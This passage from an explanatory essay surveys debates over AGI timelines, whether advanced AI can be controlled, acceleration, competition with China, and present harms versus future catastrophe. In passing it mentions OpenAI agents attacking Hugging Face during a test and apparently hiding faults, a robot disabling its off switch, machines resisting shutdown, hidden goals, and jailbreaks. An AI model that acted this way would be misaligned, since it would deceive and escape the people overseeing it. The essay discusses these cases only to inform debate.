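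In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that LLMs had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. But they argued that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success at particular tasks, however hard, doesn't establish it. That definition predates chatbots, so they didn't invent it to avoid conceding, though it doesn't specify how much unfamiliar work an AI would have to handle to qualify.

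Critics still point mostly to AI's weaknesses in learning from experience and acting in the physical world. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents couldn't keep learning on the job. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes him saying that LLMs solve complex maths problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems", but the remark doesn't include a new date for AGI. Patel had argued for a year and a half that poor learning made AI less productive, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) he said he now expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks the weakness is real, so the two men disagree mainly about how long it will last.

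Robots have changed less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in September 2026 that no humanoid robot working anywhere was close to 1% as productive as a person.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns against forecasting from AI's current weaknesses at all. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computerisation would depend on how well programmers could plan for every contingency, and later developments proved them wrong. A newer extrapolation also failed, mainly because developers switched to systems that learn from unlabelled data. A list of what AI can't do describes present methods. Most researchers in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up those methods would produce AGI, but that doesn't show how quickly someone will find better ones.

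### Strong AI that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, through a long series of inventions, products and reorganisations that people largely control. They count those technologies as "normal" too, so they aren't predicting a small effect, and their argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption. Methods are underlying inventions such as LLMs, applications are products that use them, and adoption is what people and organisations then do with those products. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, which have the same title, give an example. Somebody invents the LLM, and a company puts it in a code editor. Individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and much later society may adapt to extremely personalised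 software.

These stages move at different speeds. A company can release a better model within months, while a hospital that wants to use it may need years to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Electricity took about forty years to make American factories much more productive. Owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor, and the big gains came only after they redesigned the factory floor around many small motors. According to a summary of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its technical abilities in fields where errors are dangerous. They distrust benchmarks for the same reason. An AI that passes a law exam shows that methods have improved, but the exam tests little of what practising lawyers do.

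"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most of the risk from AI should be managed at deployment, because the harm comes from particular uses. An LLM asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the reader will be a customer or a fraud victim, but an email filter or a bank has more information to judge by. The paper therefore favours strengthening defences like these and puts less weight on building a model that nobody can misuse. It calls the general aim resilience. On loss of control, it argues that no sensible organisation would put an AI in charge of something critical until it had performed well in less important jobs.

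Kokotajlo's worry about hidden goals directly challenges that last step. The attack on Hugging Face is also awkward for them, since it happened during a test. An AI company can also use its own invention as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or regulators, and *AI 2027* sets its intelligence explosion inside such a company. Even dangerous fields don't always adopt AI slowly. In March 2026, Marcus complained in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that governments had started using unreliable AI in war.

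It is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that their worldview may seem "almost tautological". They also tell readers that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them, because their thesis doesn't depend on how good one model is. For the same reason, a brilliant model wouldn't refute them. But they do make one claim that events could contradict, which is that no threshold of ability will bring sudden impacts. They would be wrong if AI took over most of medicine or law within two or three years of becoming able to do the work.

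### Why many inputs may have to grow together

Erdil expects much more disruption than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks AI could eventually make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has, but only after automating much of it. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about twenty years for AI to automate all remote work (jobs that people can do from home), with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

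Erdil's main argument estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for remote work, and asks when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI runs on, would earn that much. Nvidia would get there in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, but it would take centuries if revenue kept growing by the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chose a path in between because very fast growth usually slows. For example, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

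The result depends heavily on how much growth slows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 30% (Erdil's path) | 26 |
| 50% (the same dollar increase every year) | 127 |

Erdil wrote that allowing for any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. That claim is too strong with these round numbers, because a mild slowdown gives a timeline of only about ten years.

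He checks the date with a second estimate, based on computing power. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. On current price trends, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy about 10²⁶ in twenty years, ten times as much as all human brains. Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. But nobody knows the figure for the brain precisely. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil put it at 10¹⁶, which would remove the tenfold margin.

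Both estimates would be far too slow if AI could improve itself without much new hardware. Erdil calls this a software-only singularity, and short timelines usually rely on this version of the intelligence explosion. He objects that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips and data. If every serious idea takes a week to test on the same data centre, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. He also thinks a researcher's job is messier than writing code, so AI may not automate it much earlier than other remote work.

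He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, AI algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months while the stock of chips grew little. In November 2026, after joining Google DeepMind, he gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His definitions may have shifted between the two estimates, but he seems to take a fast intelligence explosion more seriously than he did in 2025.

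His other timelines have also become shorter. The earliest median in the table comes from *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, and the next from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 40 years away |
| March 2025 | US economy grows by more than 5% a year | 2055–2060 |
| April 2025 | AI automates all remote work | About 2045 |
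| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the rows don't form a single series. But the 2023 and April 2025 milestones are similar, and Erdil halved his estimate of the wait between those two forecasts. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online video game store, and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. According to Moravec's paradox, such skills are hard to build into machines. If AI gained them on time and the economy still changed gradually, that would support Erdil's view over both LeCun's and Kokotajlo's. Superintelligence in 2027, which Kokotajlo expects, would prove Erdil wrong.

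### Long timelines and strong regulation

Marcus told VentureBeat in 2022 that things might change "in fifty or even twenty years", according to *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*. A year later he testified to the US Senate that AI should undergo a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. He wants regulation because AI systems are unreliable and people use them anyway. In a March 2026 essay, he warns that their use in war could cause thousands or millions of unnecessary deaths. He partly blames people who say AGI is near, arguing that they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced governments they needed the technology.

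LeCun is much less worried about the machines themselves. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he blames the Hugging Face attack on leaky, badly designed test environments. He does fear that a few companies will control AI. In November 2026 TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, quoted him calling "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

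Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against treating AI as a future superintelligence, and a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell points out that their essay gives no reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Erdil's long timeline led him to start a company instead. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, the two were launching Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

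## The view that AI can be kept under control and should not be slowed

Erdil wants to automate all work, though he expects it to take many years. Others who want AI development to continue at full speed expect much faster results. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, thinks people will have superintelligence within a few years and looks forward to it. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicts that everyone will have a personal agent working for them day and night, and a tutor with a PhD in every subject.

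In 2025 two of President Trump's advisers opposed regulation for nearly the opposite reason. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Garrison Lovely quotes both in an MIT Technology Review article, whose opening appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Kokotajlo told Lovely that the posts were "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell replied that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". He is right that a danger twenty years away would justify research now, but the date matters more in deciding whether to slow companies down this year.

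Zuckerberg, Sacks and Krishnan could all be right about policy even if they are wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. Whether their policy is right depends on whether people can control advanced AI and on what would be lost by waiting.

### Why AI might be easy to control

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) that people own and control AI "like any other technology", and that it has no goals of its own because it isn't alive. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still plays to win. Having a task is enough to give Russell's coffee robot a reason to disable its off switch.

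Yann LeCun has a better argument. He thinks people want to dominate each other because evolution made them that way, and that machines won't have the same drive unless somebody builds it in. Engineers could write safety rules into the penalty that his proposed AI minimises when it plans:

total penalty = Σ [task penalty(s) + safety penalty(s)]

The sum runs over every situation, s, that the plan would lead to. If the safety penalty for swinging a knife near a person is large enough, a kitchen robot will reject any plan that involves it, however quickly the plan would make dinner. In LeCun's 2022 position paper, part of the penalty is permanent, so later training can't weaken it.

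The rules cover only what the engineers thought of, and a capable planner may find whatever they missed. LeCun replies that engineers will improve the rules step by step, as they did with jet engines. That works if faults show up while they are still small, which Kokotajlo doubts. LeCun's argument is also about a design that companies don't yet sell. In his 2023 talks he called today's LLMs "not controllable", so he gives little reassurance about the systems companies are racing to improve.

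In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that neural networks like today's can be controlled. They compared AI training with the ways people influence one another. A parent can reward a child but can't see which connections in the child's brain have changed, whereas a developer can read and alter every number in a neural network. Training also adjusts those numbers directly towards the behaviour the developer rewards. Developers can run the same test thousands of times and restore an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Belrose and Pope also count jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, as a form of control, because the user gets the AI to do what the user wants.

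Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes himself is much more pessimistic.

Pope had also challenged the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 prize in 2023 for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its values diverge from ours. Pope argued that human abilities jumped when people began passing on what they learned, so each generation no longer had to start again. Evolution could shape genes, but it had little direct influence on what people learned during their lives. AI developers train the network itself, and it already learns from what people have written, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden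 jump.

Developers can see every number in a network and still not know what the network is trying to do. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects that training can produce good behaviour without making human values the system's goal, and that success with weaker systems may not carry over to superhuman ones. Belrose and Pope answer that human values are common in the training data and fairly easy to learn, so an AI should learn them before it becomes dangerous. It is plausible that an AI will come to understand human values this way, but it could understand them without acting on them. The attack on Hugging Face counts at least against the word "easy", because OpenAI had full access to its agents and still got behaviour it didn't want.

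### What delay would cost

Even a 1% chance of extinction is large by ordinary safety standards, so people who accept that figure need a reason to run the risk. According to NAB Amplify, Andreessen thinks AI will improve medicine and raise productivity so much that developing it is a moral obligation. In an October 2023 manifesto, he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

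A rough calculation shows when this argument works. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 10% of those deaths and a one-year pause would delay that benefit by a year, the pause would result in 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. The table shows how much of the total risk the pause would have to remove.

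| Share of deaths AI would prevent | If the extinction risk is 1% | If the extinction risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% of the risk | 0.75% of the risk |
| 50% | 37.5% of the risk | 3.75% of the risk |
| 100% | 75% of the risk | 7.5% of the risk |

Going ahead looks reasonable if the risk is 1% and the medical benefits are very large, but at a 10% risk even a modestly useful pause would be justified. This calculation leaves out economic growth, which favours speed, and future generations, which favour caution. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that if every possible future person counts, cutting the extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

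A pause in AI development might not reduce the risk at all. Belrose argued in 2023 that safety researchers learn mostly by working with new models, so during a pause they would have to rely on guesswork. She also expected research to move to less careful countries and worried that chips would accumulate during a pause, a concern the AI Futures Project later shared.

Slowing the development of new models also wouldn't stop people from using the ones they have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't favour a complete halt, but he said in September 2026 that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value from existing AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Some cures will probably need better models, but Zuckerberg also wants American regulators to test and approve drugs faster so that they can keep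 up with AI. If drug trials are the bottleneck, delaying a model by a month will delay most cures by less than a month.

### Effective accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want faster AI development for its own sake. The movement began on Twitter in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the early work on AI risk. The best-known founder of e/acc, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

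Verdon argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy, and that life, intelligence and markets are all good at this. He concludes that people should help the process along. The founders wrote in their early notes that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, so an accelerationist could accept machines replacing humanity. LeCun, by contrast, thinks people will stay in charge.

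Things that tend to happen in nature, such as epidemics, aren't necessarily good. Accelerationists reply that societies that hold back will lose to those that grow. They might be right about who would win, but that isn't a reason to like the outcome.

Many people now use "accelerationist" more loosely. Lovely applies it to people who fear that overregulation will stifle the industry, though most of them don't mention thermodynamics. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more cautious version of accelerationism called d/acc. He wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular, and to keep any one organisation from controlling them.

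### Who would hold the power

Zuckerberg also worries about a few organisations controlling AI. He thinks that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. One person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people could use them to fix their own systems. He concludes that restricting what individuals can do with AI is dangerous, because it leaves the power with whoever is exempt.

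In 2023, Andreessen compared AI regulation with American Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers because it made them rich. He suspected that some AI executives, like the bootleggers, wanted new rules because they would profit if those rules kept out start-ups and open-source competitors.

Others who dislike concentrated power don't trust Meta to prevent it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long wanted AI to be decentralised, objected that balancing power among a system's users doesn't balance control of the system itself, according to Shimabukuro (2026), a blogger who wrote his account with an AI's help. If Meta runs everyone's superintelligence, it can change it or take it away. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that Meta can't see into, a board that must approve safety criteria, and some open-source models. People could run the open-source models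 without Meta, which partly answers Goertzel's objection, but only if they can afford the computers.

The lawyer example also fits some dangers better than others. In court, each side can answer the other, but someone who releases an engineered virus might infect many people before anyone can make a vaccine, even if everyone has an equally good AI. Zuckerberg accepts that there is little precedent for this. He would control dangerous materials, speed up work on cures and tighten the rules if harmful cases appeared. That plan is sensible if the first case harms few people.

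Zuckerberg also describes a problem that his plan may not solve. A self-improving AI, he writes, might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same power supply. It could then use 1% of the world's computing power and still outperform the other 99%. He proposes that several companies reach this stage together and commit most of their computing power to users. But that larger share wouldn't protect users from an AI with a hundredfold advantage unless they got the same improvements almost as quickly as the AI made them. He says companies copy each other's innovations within months, though he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable".

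### Competition with China

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both.

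If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little which country builds it first. Bessent's side can reply that if America paused, China would still build the same dangerous system a little later. That is a strong argument against America pausing alone, but a weaker one against the kind of joint pause that Kokotajlo and MIRI propose, where the difficulty is checking that each country keeps its word. Geoffrey Hinton told Lovely that China's leaders understand the danger better than others do because many of them are engineers. But he said this just after meeting the party secretary of Shanghai, and one meeting is weak evidence of what China would sign.

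Zuckerberg's argument allows for some delay. He says that holding back American models by even a month could lose the lead, but that taking more time may be safer when the lead is more than a few months. His support for open-source AI complicates his argument, because Chinese companies can use open American models too. He even defends distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. He thinks wide distribution will spread American values, and he may value that more than secrecy.

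### The refusal to slow down together

When Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed a slower pace in September 2026, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed. Both oppose a collective slowdown, though neither thinks a company should release something unsafe. Huang said companies should pause if a product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its AI agent Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. In The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he says he sees no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination". A month earlier he had written that companies should coordinate if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behaviour, so he seems to allow an exception.

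Zuckerberg expects customers to enforce safety, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions. That gives companies a good reason to fix faults that customers notice. But Hugging Face wasn't the customer in OpenAI's test, and buyers can't punish a company for a fault that its AI hides. Zuckerberg also says that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Liability helps with damage that a company can afford to pay for, but it can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe. Meta's history is another reason for doubt, since in August it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled people about the harm its social media platforms could do to children.

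Huang is more dismissive of the danger. He told CBS there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also said Hinton's estimate of 10–20% wasn't "grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton had already called such figures a "wild guess", but Huang doesn't offer a calculation for zero either. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that AI companies don't claim the risk is zero. Huang's figure also extends only to 2030, while many of the higher estimates cover a decade or more.

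Huang suspects that people who warn about AI have other motives. In January he asked whether they wanted regulations that would "suffocate startups", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop*. By September he was suggesting that they wanted to sell cybersecurity products and were really asking for relief from existing laws. Some companies may want all of these things. But Huang's motives are no purer, since he sells chips to much of the industry and would lose money in a slowdown. The danger could also be real whatever anyone's motives are.

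The Trump administration mostly agrees with Huang. Business Today reports that Trump called the fears a "hoax" in a phone call with Huang and said existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. It also reports that Sacks argued companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow themselves down without asking the government to step in. However, according to TVW, American intelligence agencies can examine the most advanced models before release, only if the developer volunteers.

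## The view that present harms should come before future catastrophe

Timnit Gebru agrees with Trump and Huang that warnings of extinction are overblown, but she wants AI companies held liable for what their systems do. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the risks of LLMs. According to TIME, she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", warned that LLMs were costly, used a lot of energy and tended to reproduce racism. Her co-authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru, Bender and others in AI ethics argue that AI already harms people and that governments should deal with those harms first. They seldom write papers with AI safety researchers.

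### Who AI already harms

In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Such mistakes matter more when the police use similar software. In 2020 officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after a facial recognition program picked out his driving-licence photo. LLMs can learn prejudice from their training data. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru says that the internet "represents hegemonic views", and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male.

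AI can also harm the people who help to make it and those whose jobs it threatens. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and child abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao says executives are laying people off because they think AI can do the work, whether or not it can. She would rather companies built tools that help doctors and teachers than tools meant to replace them. If Hao is right, people can lose their jobs to AI long before anyone builds AGI.

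Another complaint is about the companies' power. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours regulation, says Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by gathering so much data, computing power and money that they could push out or buy competitors.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, makes a moral argument for starting with these harms. In an interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that if we wait for a danger that includes the most privileged person in the world, we imply that the threats to everyone else didn't matter until then.

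That is a good reason to act on present harms now, but not to neglect future ones, since extinction would kill low-wage workers too. Many people in this camp therefore add that superintelligence is a fantasy. Gebru says she keeps having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". If she is right, present harms come first, but then the dispute is mostly about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible needs a different reason to stop talking about it, such as evidence that talking about it does harm.

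### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also ask why anyone would want to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits, such as ageing |
| Extropianism | An early form of transhumanism that stresses free markets and endless growth |
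| Singularitarianism | An intelligence explosion is coming, and people should help it go well |
| Cosmism | People should merge with technology and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better (here, the online community that Yudkowsky helped to start) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a leading moral priority |

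Torres explains in the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience. Bostrom, for example, has ties to several of these movements, and listing every movement for each person in the paper became unmanageable.

Besides linking these people to each other, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind AGI come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Transhumanism and eugenics are historically linked through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. According to Gebru and Torres, racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the movement produces systems that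 harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

The obvious reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to find racial bias in AI. Likewise, whether Bostrom is right that a machine would resist being switched off doesn't depend on which movements he belonged to. If Gebru and Torres are right about the values of the people building AGI, that may even be a reason to worry more about what those people will build.

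The origins of these ideas are more relevant to whether AGI is worth wanting. A company that promises utopia has to decide what a good life is and whose opinion counts, and the history of its ideas may show what it has overlooked. But the thesis probably overstates ideology's role in the present race. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and investors can want such systems without believing in cosmism. The bundle also includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban the technology, and people who want to build it.

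Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build AI for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety tests for a system if they know what it is for. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from October 2026, gives AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of such a system. Its success earned a Nobel prize.

### Three claims about distraction

*Nature* put the best-known complaint in the title of a 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. This distraction argument usually combines three claims:

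- Attention is limited.
- Concern about catastrophe takes attention away from present harms.
- AI companies gain from that concern.

Talk of superintelligence could benefit AI companies without reducing concern about bias, or it could reduce that concern while hurting the companies. Attention is certainly limited, but that doesn't show that the talk displaces concern about bias, because someone who spends an evening reading about extinction might otherwise have read about football.

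*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

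Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how big its impact would be.

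The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings. The P value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
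| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for present harms was a fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact, though the result just missed significance. But the third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more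 likely.

When Hoes announced the results, she called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom", so she wasn't trying to please the people who hold it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes her for the phrase but welcomes the finding.

This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least in the short run. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from following years of news coverage. The earlier experiments also asked for rankings, but the published test of distraction uses separate ratings, so participants could give every danger a high score. A foundation with $10 million to give away can't give every danger priority, and neither can a parliament with time for one AI bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to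 funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

### Money and laws

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four institutional effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

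They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and usually played down the risks of their products.

Their best evidence comes from government policy. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

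Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That seems fair given the evidence so far, but it doesn't show that there is no distraction. Newsom might have signed more bills on present harms if nobody had been arguing about SB 1047. Interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, as they say, but it might otherwise have grown faster. They ask critics to prove cause and effect, while much of their own evidence consists of trends and examples. One of them, Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, although that doesn't make their argument wrong.

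They accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing racist text from training data could make an LLM less biased without doing much to stop a later system escaping control. Other measures could help with both problems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely.

Even campaigners who fear extinction may have practical reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting public campaign, but that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

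### Are the warnings marketing?

The argument about motives intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei said he mostly agreed with him. When Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slower pace, Gebru interpreted their support as a sales pitch. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says they market faulty systems as "superintelligent" and lobby for self-regulation so that courts can't hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants from the people meant to control it.

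Gebru thinks the warnings carry an implicit message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she links this rhetoric to defence contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. She adds that the companies are now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Her theory is hard to test if both selling shares and not selling them confirm it, although companies can change tactics.

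She also describes asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change. He said climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but AI could. This suggests his fear is older than the present share sales, though he may still be glad if that fear helps him.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centre construction just when AI companies need to grow fast to justify their valuations. The investor Gavin Baker likewise said in August that Amodei had helped to fuel a backlash against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. Amodei answered that he discusses risks and benefits about equally, and that a fairer criticism would be that AI companies haven't yet delivered what they promised. Baker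 and Gebru could both be partly right, because a warning might make one company look responsible while making the whole industry less popular.

Companies' actions on regulation are better evidence than their statements. In August 2024, The Nation reported that none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047, although some of their leaders had talked about extinction. Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The episode counts against the idea that companies talk about catastrophe because they want *any* law about it, but it fits Gebru's complaint that they want to regulate themselves. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks public fear means companies can't oppose every rule, so they try to put themselves "in the driver's seat" (AI Now Institute, *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*).

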